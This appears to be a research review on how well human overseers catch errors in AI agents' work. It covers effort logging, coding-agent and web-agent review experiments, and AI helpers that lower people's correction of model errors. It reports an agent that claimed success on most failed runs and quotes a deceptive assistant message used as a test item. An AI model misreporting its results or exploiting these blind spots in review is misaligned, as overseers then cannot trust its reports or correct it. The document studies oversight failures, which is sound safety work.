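The simplest way to separate checking time from repair time is to record the *time to first verdict*. The interface can have a "something is wrong here" button that records the time before the overseer explains or fixes anything, and it can log repair time separately. Time to first verdict is still an imperfect measure of how thoroughly someone searches, because a person who spots an error can stop at once, while a person who finds nothing may read to the end. Times on correct outputs avoid this problem and give a better idea of how long each person usually searches. Researchers can then test whether people who search longer catch more of the planted errors.

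Comparing people with their own usual times removes some of the differences in reading speed, experience and equipment. Approving an output after 20 seconds is normal for someone who usually takes 25 seconds on an output of that length, but worth checking for someone who usually takes 90. Medians make better baselines than means because a few very long times can distort a mean. In the dropout experiment, the mean time for a final decision was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9. The baseline should also come from a fixed early period, because if it keeps updating, someone who gradually stops reading will always look normal.

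It is often more useful to log whether the overseer opened the *decisive evidence*, the one source that exposes the error. Suppose an agent books a hotel for the wrong month and only the confirmation email shows it. Of 100 overseers, 40 open the email and 30 of them reject the booking. Of the 60 who don't open it, three reject the booking anyway. The detection rate is 33%, but the log also shows that 57 of the 67 people who missed the error never opened the email, while the other ten opened it and didn't notice. Displaying the email next to the booking might help the first group, while the second may need the dates to stand out more. Those who opened the email caught the error 75% of the time, but they were probably more careful to begin with, so we shouldn't expect the same rate if everyone saw it.

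Any rule based on logs needs testing against seeded errors before anyone relies on it. Researchers could use one group's data to choose a rule, such as "opened the source and kept it open for ten seconds", and then test whether it predicts which errors a different group catches. Similarly, *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that measuring the error rate of software that blocks or allows agents' actions requires examples whose correct answers are known, so the share of actions it blocks is not an error rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends checking separately whether decisions arrive in time when late ones would be useless.

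In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in 2026, Sabri proposes a different kind of evidence. Before approving a request, the overseer types a plain-language prediction of what the agent will do, and the researchers compare it with what the agent does. A wrong prediction would reveal a misunderstanding that would not show up in a click on "approve". The poster gives no results. Writing a prediction also makes people think about the request, so performance with this design may not show how they behave when they only have to click.

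### When logged effort becomes a target

A measure that tracks checking may stop doing so once people's pay depends on it, because they then have a reason to manipulate it. Companies already reward easily counted activity. A *Harvard Business Review* article excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports that some firms reward employees for the number of tokens (units of text that AI models process) they use, and that Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers.

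Oversight logs would encourage similar behaviour. If a company requires 75 seconds before approval, overseers can do something else until the time has passed. If it counts opened sources, they can open and close them without reading them. Quotas for comments and rejections would produce trivial comments and false alarms. As with the operators' logs that Bainbridge described, a complete record would not prove that anyone had paid attention.

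Scoring people on seeded errors and false alarms is harder to cheat than scoring them on logs, but overseers might still learn to look only for the kinds of error their employer plants. Logs are probably safer for finding out why a team missed something than for ranking its members.

*Habituation at the Gate* suggests auditing long runs of approvals, but even a long run is weak evidence that a particular reviewer isn't checking. If 95% of outputs are correct, a reviewer who never makes a mistake has a 36% chance of approving any given 20 in a row. The audit would still be worthwhile if it meant rechecking the approved work rather than treating the run as misconduct.

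### The privacy of overseers

Monitoring whether overseers check can also expose private information about them. Keystroke logs may contain passwords and private messages. Heart-rate data can reveal health problems, and unusual response times may reveal that someone has a disability. People who know that their employer is timing them may also slow down, so the log would not show how they normally work.

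Secret tests avoid that change in behaviour but make consent harder to obtain. The students in Hutchison and colleagues' study agreed to take part, and the researchers replaced their names with ID codes. The researchers didn't tell them in advance that some suggestions were deliberately wrong, because that would have defeated the purpose, and a university ethics board approved the deception. A company that plants errors in its employees' work may have no such board, and employees may not feel free to refuse. The company could at least tell them that tests happen, without saying when.

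The company can also collect less data. *Persona Guardrail* keeps raw prompts and responses out of its routine records, restricts access to any content it retains for debugging, and deletes that content on a schedule. Its rules are for an automated filter's logs, but they would suit human overseers' logs equally well. The company can find out whether someone opened the hotel's confirmation email by logging whether they did, and perhaps when, without recording their screen.

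*Habituation at the Gate* proposes dashboards that show reviewers their own approval rates over time alongside defects found later. If only the reviewer can see the dashboard, they can learn from a decline in their own standards without having a reason to hide it.

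## What people miss when they review AI agents' work

An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it has done its job. *CURA* (2026), which describes a monitor for computer-using agents, tested an agent on 361 tasks. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 runs that failed, and it never declared a failure. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone.

The reviewer therefore has to find the mistake in the work itself. An experiment with a coding agent shows how people try to do this and where they go wrong.

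### How 43 of 71 silent errors got through

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function. Its code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent error in two, and failed visibly in two, with a comment that explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the requirements. Each function had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. One person did nothing on their last silent-error task, which left 71 silent-error cases.

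Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40, they looked into a risk that followed from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the error, such as a wrong total. They recognised the error in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors by other means, at least one by reading and directly editing the code. In total, they fixed 28 of the 71 errors (39%) and left 43 unfixed.

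| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Participant checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Participant tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |

Only six of these errors got through because the person did no checking of their own. In 28 other cases, the person did some general checking, such as rerunning the supplied example, but never produced any evidence of the error. One participant who did find an error noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters. They tested this themselves, and the code failed.

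In five cases, the evidence was available, but the participant didn't see what it meant. An interface that ran the right test automatically might not have helped these participants unless it also explained the result.

The 39% is the share of errors that participants fixed, and they detected slightly more. If they noticed the two errors that they fixed by other means, they detected 32 of the 71, or 45%. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants objected to code in the tasks where it was correct.

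The counts for the middle stages are approximate because they depend on how the researchers classified participants' messages and test code. Two researchers independently classified about a quarter of this material and agreed on 75% of it (a kappa of 0.63).

### Easy errors, hard errors and the second round

The share of errors that participants fixed varied enormously between tasks.

| Task | Silent error | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) | Average minutes |
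|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Build a queue from waiting-list requests | Keeps a person's first request listed, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
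| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The error in the class times was a single character, "<=" where the code needed "<", and it did harm only when one class ended at the exact moment another began. Refunds were one of the three kinds of charge that the billing function had to handle, so a refund was an obvious thing to test. With about twelve people per task, these rates are rough. The 95% intervals run from about 1% to 35% for the class times and from 47% to 91% for the refunds. Still, the intervals don't overlap, and the overall figure of 39% would have changed considerably with a different set of six errors. The researchers had not noticed the difference in difficulty when they piloted the tasks.

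More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent errors. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the experiment on Python assertions, no kind of experience predicted accuracy, so skill may help only when reviewers can run and explore a whole program.

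After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been right. They fixed 51% of the silent errors in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do some checking of their own (about 91% in both rounds), but their checks were more relevant. They also got better at recognising an error when they had produced evidence of it, doing so in 19 of 20 cases in the second round, compared with 11 of 15 in the first. Only the improvements in recognising and fixing errors were statistically significant.

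Practice may explain part of this. But one participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". By the second round, people knew from experience that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. The first-round figure of 28% is probably closer to what happens when people have no particular reason to be suspicious.

### Feeling confident and feeling thorough

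Participants were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in code with a silent error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they had left the error in and 4.30 when they had fixed it. In the second round, after they had seen their results, the averages were 3.94 and 4.22.

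Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. The average was 4.14 for the errors they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent error and left the other. Ten of them rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they fixed the error, four rated both tasks the same, and one rated it as less thorough. But the ratings were not useful for comparing people, since those who generally called themselves thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than those who didn't.

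This result calls for caution because participants gave the rating at the end of each task. Someone who has just found and fixed a bug has good reason to think they were thorough, so the rating may partly reflect the discovery. That would make it less useful for predicting which unexamined work needs a second look.

### Pauses, eye movements and heart rate

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. These times include the repair, so they don't show how much longer the successful participants searched. Tasks that took longer didn't have more fixes overall. The billing task was the quickest and had the most fixes, while the class times task was the second slowest and had the fewest.

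The logs show that participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the error and 43% when they didn't. The researchers tested 21 keyboard and cursor measures, which raises the risk of a chance finding, but this difference was large enough (*p* < 0.001) to remain significant after correcting for that. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movements did not distinguish the two groups. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people used this time to read, reread the requirements or think about unusual cases. Some of the pauses could also come from the repair, since people who ask the agent to fix something don't type while they wait.

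Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. When the researchers pooled everyone's data, successful tasks had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) than unsuccessful ones, at 147 a minute against 167. But the sixteen people who fixed one error and left the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. The pooled difference therefore seems to reflect differences between people more than differences in how they checked. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish correct code from faulty code, or errors that people fixed from errors they left, though arousal declined gradually over the session.

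### Does a visible failure keep people alert?

Before the experiment, one interviewee said that an AI's invented citation "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether such a shock carries over to the next task, and on the whole it did not. Participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after one.

The researchers then divided the later cases by timing. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit Parasuraman's account of complacency if a single success is enough to put people at ease again.

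The result is fragile, and Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call it suggestive. The 11 cases came from six people. The two groups add up to 13 fixes in 35 cases, or 37%, but the paper gives 40%, so the published figures differ by one case. That matters because one more fix in the smaller group would raise the *p*-value of a simple comparison from about 0.02 to about 0.14. Everyone had also seen a visible failure by the second round, so even the people in the "before" group had already had a warning.

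### Three displays and a redesign

Overseers can run code to test it, but much of what agents produce, such as a price or a list of recommendations, offers nothing to test. The overseer has to rely on the trace or repeat the research. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people review such answers from Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, which included the aquarium task, participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to after working on something else. Several had doubts but didn't follow them up. One noticed that the agent had not taken its aquarium prices from the official website, then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

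For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries of the trace by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text and linked its claims to screenshots. A *specification* listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave an acceptable verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. (For some tasks, "insufficient information" counted as acceptable.) Each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the tasks could explain the differences. The specification also took people the longest, and some complained that it presented the answer without its context.

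The third study tested a display that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement showed the relevant text and highlighted the matching part of the screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The participants could also use a web browser.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two correct verdicts out of 48. Readers can work out from the published averages where those two verdicts came from.

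| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to detect an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) when detecting an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People detected no more errors with the new display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People who detected errors did so about 40 seconds faster with it, although the 95% interval includes no difference.

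The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a correct one (3.64 against 5.05). With the new display this difference disappeared, and people were most confident when they had missed an error. The increase in confidence on missed errors is the clearest effect in the study, but its interval only just excludes zero, and the study contained only four wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green check marks, some of them wrong, added to people's confidence.

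The original display may also have performed better in the study than it would in everyday use. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, and several said they would never put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Why a reasonable process misleads people

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

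Checking the agent's process is reasonable because the list of steps will show whether it skipped a step or took an odd one. One task depended on reviews by people with children, and a participant caught the error by seeing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. But a list of steps can't show that the agent carried out a sensible step badly. In the first study, participants asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. The agent went to the right site, searched it and saved the results, which is what a person would do. In most of the failed attempts, it had not scrolled down to the appetizer section. A summary of its actions would look the same whether or not it had found everything.

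*From Review to Reuse* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. People reviewed finished agent runs either in a chat window or as a diagram of the workflow, and they were more successful with the diagram on every task. The diagram's benefit was clearer when the error was visible in the workflow's structure. In another task, the agent had mistaken a fictional place in a CV for a real location in Europe. The workflow's structure would not reveal that error, because the step ("check whether the location is in Europe") was correct.

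A trace also draws attention to what the agent found and away from what it overlooked. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies said people "can only validate by the path they go through", even though the web has many other sources. Another, in the last study, said they were "sort of trusting" that the agent's search was complete, because they could check individual facts but not whether anything was missing. Simply seeing evidence could also persuade people. One person who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

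People also tended to check what was easy to check. In the last study, nine of the twelve participants checked things like the arithmetic, and some compared the text with the screenshots, but they missed errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal that an agent multiplied the wrong ticket price by the right number of visits. Similarly, the 23 general checks in the coding experiment tested something real, but not the part that was wrong.

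Longer traces don't solve this, because people stop reading them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of failures in delegated work, also concludes that showing an agent's actions does not ensure effective oversight. It recommends organising actions by goal instead of by time, and pointing out when the agent departs from the user's request. The assumptions list in the Magentic-UI specification is a modest version of the same idea. Participants liked it, and two used it to find errors. It could have shown the aquarium participants that the youth price was an estimate.

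### Watching an agent while it works

Reviewing a finished answer is too late if the agent has already sent an email or paid for something. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. Some centred on a plan for the task.

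The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening did not improve to the same degree. A plan can prevent problematic actions without making the overseer any better at noticing them. A company that counted only incidents would not be able to tell whether its overseers had improved until the agent did something the plan had not foreseen.

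Participants' comments suggested that whether they intervened depended on whether the risky moment looked like one that needed their judgement, as well as on having a stop button. This resembles the difference between silent and visible errors in the coding experiment, except that the overseer of a running agent may have only seconds to act. No strategy scored best on all the participants' own ratings.

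Supervision can help people avoid manipulation, but it sometimes leaves tasks unfinished. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined website designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. They often avoided them by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which means they used a low criterion for intervening. The agent's plan and its actions appeared in separate panels, and eight participants described switching between them and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

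### Shortcuts that developers take

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted while it was running. The researchers think this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to review afterwards. When developers suspected a problem during a run, it was usually because of an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

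Reviewing the code afterwards was hard for different reasons. The developers hadn't written it, so they understood it less well, and there was a lot of it. Every time they asked for a correction, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else, and they coped with all this by taking shortcuts.

Besides treating passing tests as proof, many of the developers assumed the agent had done what its plan described. One said they looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. They also glanced over function names and inputs, or read the agent's summary of its changes, and looked closer only if something seemed out of place. They trusted the agent most with the things they knew least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," they said, but they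 admitted they were not a good judge of Go code.

These habits closely match the failures in the experiments. A developer who checks the plan is in the same position as the Magentic-UI participants who approved of a sensible process. A developer who relies on the tests would have handed in all 71 silent errors. The Go programmer, who opened every file, would look careful in a log, but beginners in the coding experiment fixed only 17% of the silent errors.

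Not everyone worked this way, and whether developers took shortcuts depended partly on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions assuming the developer understood it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. We can't tell from the interviews how many errors either approach let through. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers who now leave agents to work alone for hours may no longer be able to keep review manageable by assigning small tasks.

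### How much weight such small studies can bear

The coding experiment had six silent errors and the last Magentic-UI study had four wrong answers, so a few errors that were unusually hard or easy to spot could have changed either result. Eight people took part in both of the first two Magentic-UI studies, so those studies were not fully separate.

The artificial tasks could bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors and the knowledge of being tested should both raise detection, but the lack of consequences for missing an error may lower it. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

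The findings that recur are more credible than the rates. In a laboratory study with seeded errors, in reviews of an agent's real mistakes, and in interviews about everyday work, most people did check something. They often checked what the agent or the interface showed them, which told them little about the part that was wrong. The experiments also show that people can be very sure of work in which they have missed an error, and the experiment on Python assertions found the same. These studies used different tasks and kinds of evidence, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the pattern. The results about typing pauses and fading alertness come from one experiment each and need repeating.

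Studying real work would avoid artificial tasks, but records of that work leave out errors that neither people nor agents noticed. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who made and who caught the errors while people and agents ran three live X-ray experiments together. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These figures aren't comparable with the 39% in the coding experiment, because they cover only errors that a person or an agent corrected, and other agents may have caught many of them before the human had a chance to. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human noticed when a result made no physical sense.

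## When overseers get help from another AI

One way to help overseers catch more errors is to give them a second AI system that checks the first, in the hope that people and models miss different errors. If an overseer and an AI helper each catch 60% of errors, and their misses are statistically independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, the pair still catches only 60%. Researchers call a person and a model *complementary* when they do better together than either does alone.

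An overseer who reads another AI's opinion before deciding may start to make the same mistakes as that AI. The organisation then has only one independent check, although it thinks it has two.

### Accuracy when the model is wrong

To see whether this happens, researchers divide the items by whether the helping model judged them correctly, then calculate people's accuracy on each group. If the model is right on a share *P* of the items, then

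human accuracy = *P* × *q*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *q*₀

where *q*₁ is people's accuracy on the items the model got right and *q*₀ is their accuracy on the items it got wrong.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a person working alone is right 70% of the time, both on the items the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. With the model's help, the person's accuracy rises to 85% on the items the model gets right and falls to 40% on those it gets wrong. The person's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, even though they now correct only 40% of the model's errors instead of 70%. Using the model's answers without the person would have given 80% accuracy.

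For oversight, *q*₀ matters more than the average, because a person can add something to the model's judgement only where the model is wrong. (It differs from the detection rate, since a helper's mistake can be a false alarm as well as a missed error.)

### What 416 raters did with two kinds of help

Shi and colleagues calculated both accuracies for 3,957 items from eight sets of tasks. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The raters came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

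Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while the reverse happened on 15.5%. Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found less room for improvement. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgements gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

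People were also better partners for Sonnet than Google's Gemini 3 Flash was. They corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight sets of tasks, although Gemini was more accurate overall. On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused two that people would have accepted.

One kind of help, *Top-N assistance*, used Sonnet to list up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. The candidates appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that raters would have less reason to pick the one it rated highest. The other kind, *iterative subtask delegation*, used Gemini to break the question into smaller ones. Gemini answered those on which it had high confidence and left the rest to the raters, who could also edit its answers. It then divided any unresolved questions further or drafted a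 final answer for the rater to review.

| Human accuracy, without help → with help | Top-N (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | about 76% → 84% | about 78% → 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with Top-N, but people made far fewer useful corrections. Of the roughly 1,370 items Sonnet got wrong, people corrected about 500 without help and 280 with Top-N. With Top-N, they also correctly answered about 190 more of the items Sonnet had right, but those didn't need correcting.

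The effect of help also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. Top-N lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that called for a web search. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation. With either kind of help, people also approved more of the safe plans, so they had become more willing to approve plans in general.

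### How the help misled people

Raters still tended to follow Sonnet's ranking when it was hidden from them. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception tasks and 16% on the chatbot replies. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about 50% of the time.

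The wording of Sonnet's arguments may have revealed how it ranked the candidate answers. In one conversation, an AI assistant told a user that people of their demographic were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The correct answer was that this was deceptive, and all three raters without help said so. Sonnet gave the correct answer a 5% chance and introduced the argument for it with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers said the message was not deceptive.

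Subtask delegation was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions. The smaller questions could also lead raters to a conclusion. For one pair of chatbot replies, one of Gemini's smaller questions was which reply offered "more empathetic and detailed validation". Gemini filled in reply B, then recommended B. All three raters with this help chose B, while all three without it had correctly chosen A. The raters with help chose wrongly even though they took longer overall, between 57 and 347 seconds compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the others.

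### Whether confidence can pick the right judge

If people were less confident when a model had misled them, an organisation could take the human's answer or the model's, whichever was given with more confidence. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, kinds of help and confidence measures, each with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the rule that worked best in hindsight for each combination, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

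The confidence measures did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to choose between human and AI answers. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, Gemini's had 0.68, and agreement among the three human raters had 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. One of the fitted rules always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected. Subtask delegation caused another problem by making raters more confident, which led the rules to choose their answers more often.

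Low confidence did not always stop people from deferring, either. In one deception task, a trading agent had received insider tips and told its manager about them. The three raters without help correctly said its report was not deceptive, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. The three with Top-N said it was deceptive, with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%. Sonnet's own confidence was low enough for a rule to send this item to a person. A person working alone would have corrected the error, but a person who had seen Sonnet's candidates would not have.

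### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific, and the records do not show whether they assigned people at random. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements of the robot tasks, while 43 judged them with subtask delegation. Differences between the raters could therefore explain some of the differences between conditions.

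Less able raters would probably do worse on both groups of items, though. With help, people did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following the model. Individual answers show the same pattern. With each set of tasks weighted equally, accuracy on items the model got wrong fell by about 13 points with Top-N and 11 with subtask delegation.

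Each kind of help used a different model, so the results can't show whether Top-N is worse than subtask delegation or Sonnet is a worse helper than Gemini. The researchers also classified items by the model's separate benchmark answer rather than by the advice the rater saw. The two could differ, especially on factual and cultural questions, where the benchmark models could search the web and the helpers could not. This may also explain part of the 26-point fall on the search questions.

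The researchers found and corrected two problems that had distorted the comparison. In older data, the unassisted condition had about seven judgements per search question, while the others had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so this imbalance reversed the apparent effect of the help. On the cultural questions, the software had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but fewer than 0.1% of those given with subtask delegation. The discarded answers accounted for most of subtask delegation's apparent advantage on these questions.

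### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A helper can find information for the overseer without saying what to conclude from it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with raters who judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was factually accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

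The fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of them, while a majority vote of the raters was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore tested whether the fact-checker could still help people with these sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72, gave one group no help, and showed the others different parts of the fact-checker's work.

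| What raters saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
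| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

When the AI was right, showing people search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall benefit disappeared.

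The quotations may have done no harm because an AI can find useful ones even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them, and people who saw only the quotations had to draw their own conclusions. The opposing arguments were twice as long as the next longest display. They seem to have been too much to read, and raters may have ignored them.

Jain and colleagues describe quotations without a verdict as the only display that helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. The evidence that this display helped is stronger than the evidence that it was the only one to do both. A verdict alone also did no statistically significant harm, although people were less accurate on the AI's errors with it than without help. The case against combining a verdict with reasons or a confidence score is stronger.

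Incorrect explanations can also hurt more than correct ones help. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. In the experiment on Python assertions, incomplete comments had similarly made programmers more confident.

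The benefit of the quotations did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after more practice, unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult sentences, and people were less accurate with the full display, which included the verdict and confidence, than with no help. A company that tested a helper on new staff might therefore keep using it after it had started to make their work worse.

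Practice may also explain part of the study's best overall result. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of raters when it was low. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations. But many of these raters had taken part before. In the later round, the combination was right 90.3% of the time with practised raters who had no help, so the quotations may have added only about one percentage point.

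In this arrangement, nobody checks the sentences the AI is confident about, including those it gets wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend testing evidence-only help on these confident errors. Until someone does, the finding applies only to cases where the AI is already uncertain.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If overseers decide before seeing the AI's answer, it can't influence that decision. Researchers call this a form of *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about the case before they receive advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants (30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students).

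Participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and zero on the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, classified the recording and rated their confidence, and then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

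Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about all ten recordings in the last block, so accuracy there shows how often people were right when the AI was wrong. That accuracy was 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for people who judged first. Half the recordings were abnormal, so guessing would have given 50%.

Judging first therefore did not help, and there is weak evidence that it made people worse. The effect of the order differed significantly between blocks, but comparing the two groups in the last block alone gives a *p*-value of about 0.09.

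Among people who judged before seeing the AI's answer, first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. These participants had often classified the heartbeat correctly and then changed their answer to match the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and across both groups confidence fell faster than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's, perhaps because of its advertised accuracy. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

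In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra sign that something was wrong. This doesn't seem to have made the task harder, because the first answers, which were based on the same mismatched recordings, remained about as accurate as before. A real system would rarely fail so quickly or completely, and the blocks always came in the same order.

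Judging first did not preserve error detection in the final answers, but it did record what people thought before the AI influenced them. A hospital could keep that record and send disagreements to a colleague instead of asking the same doctor to settle them. The trial did not test this.

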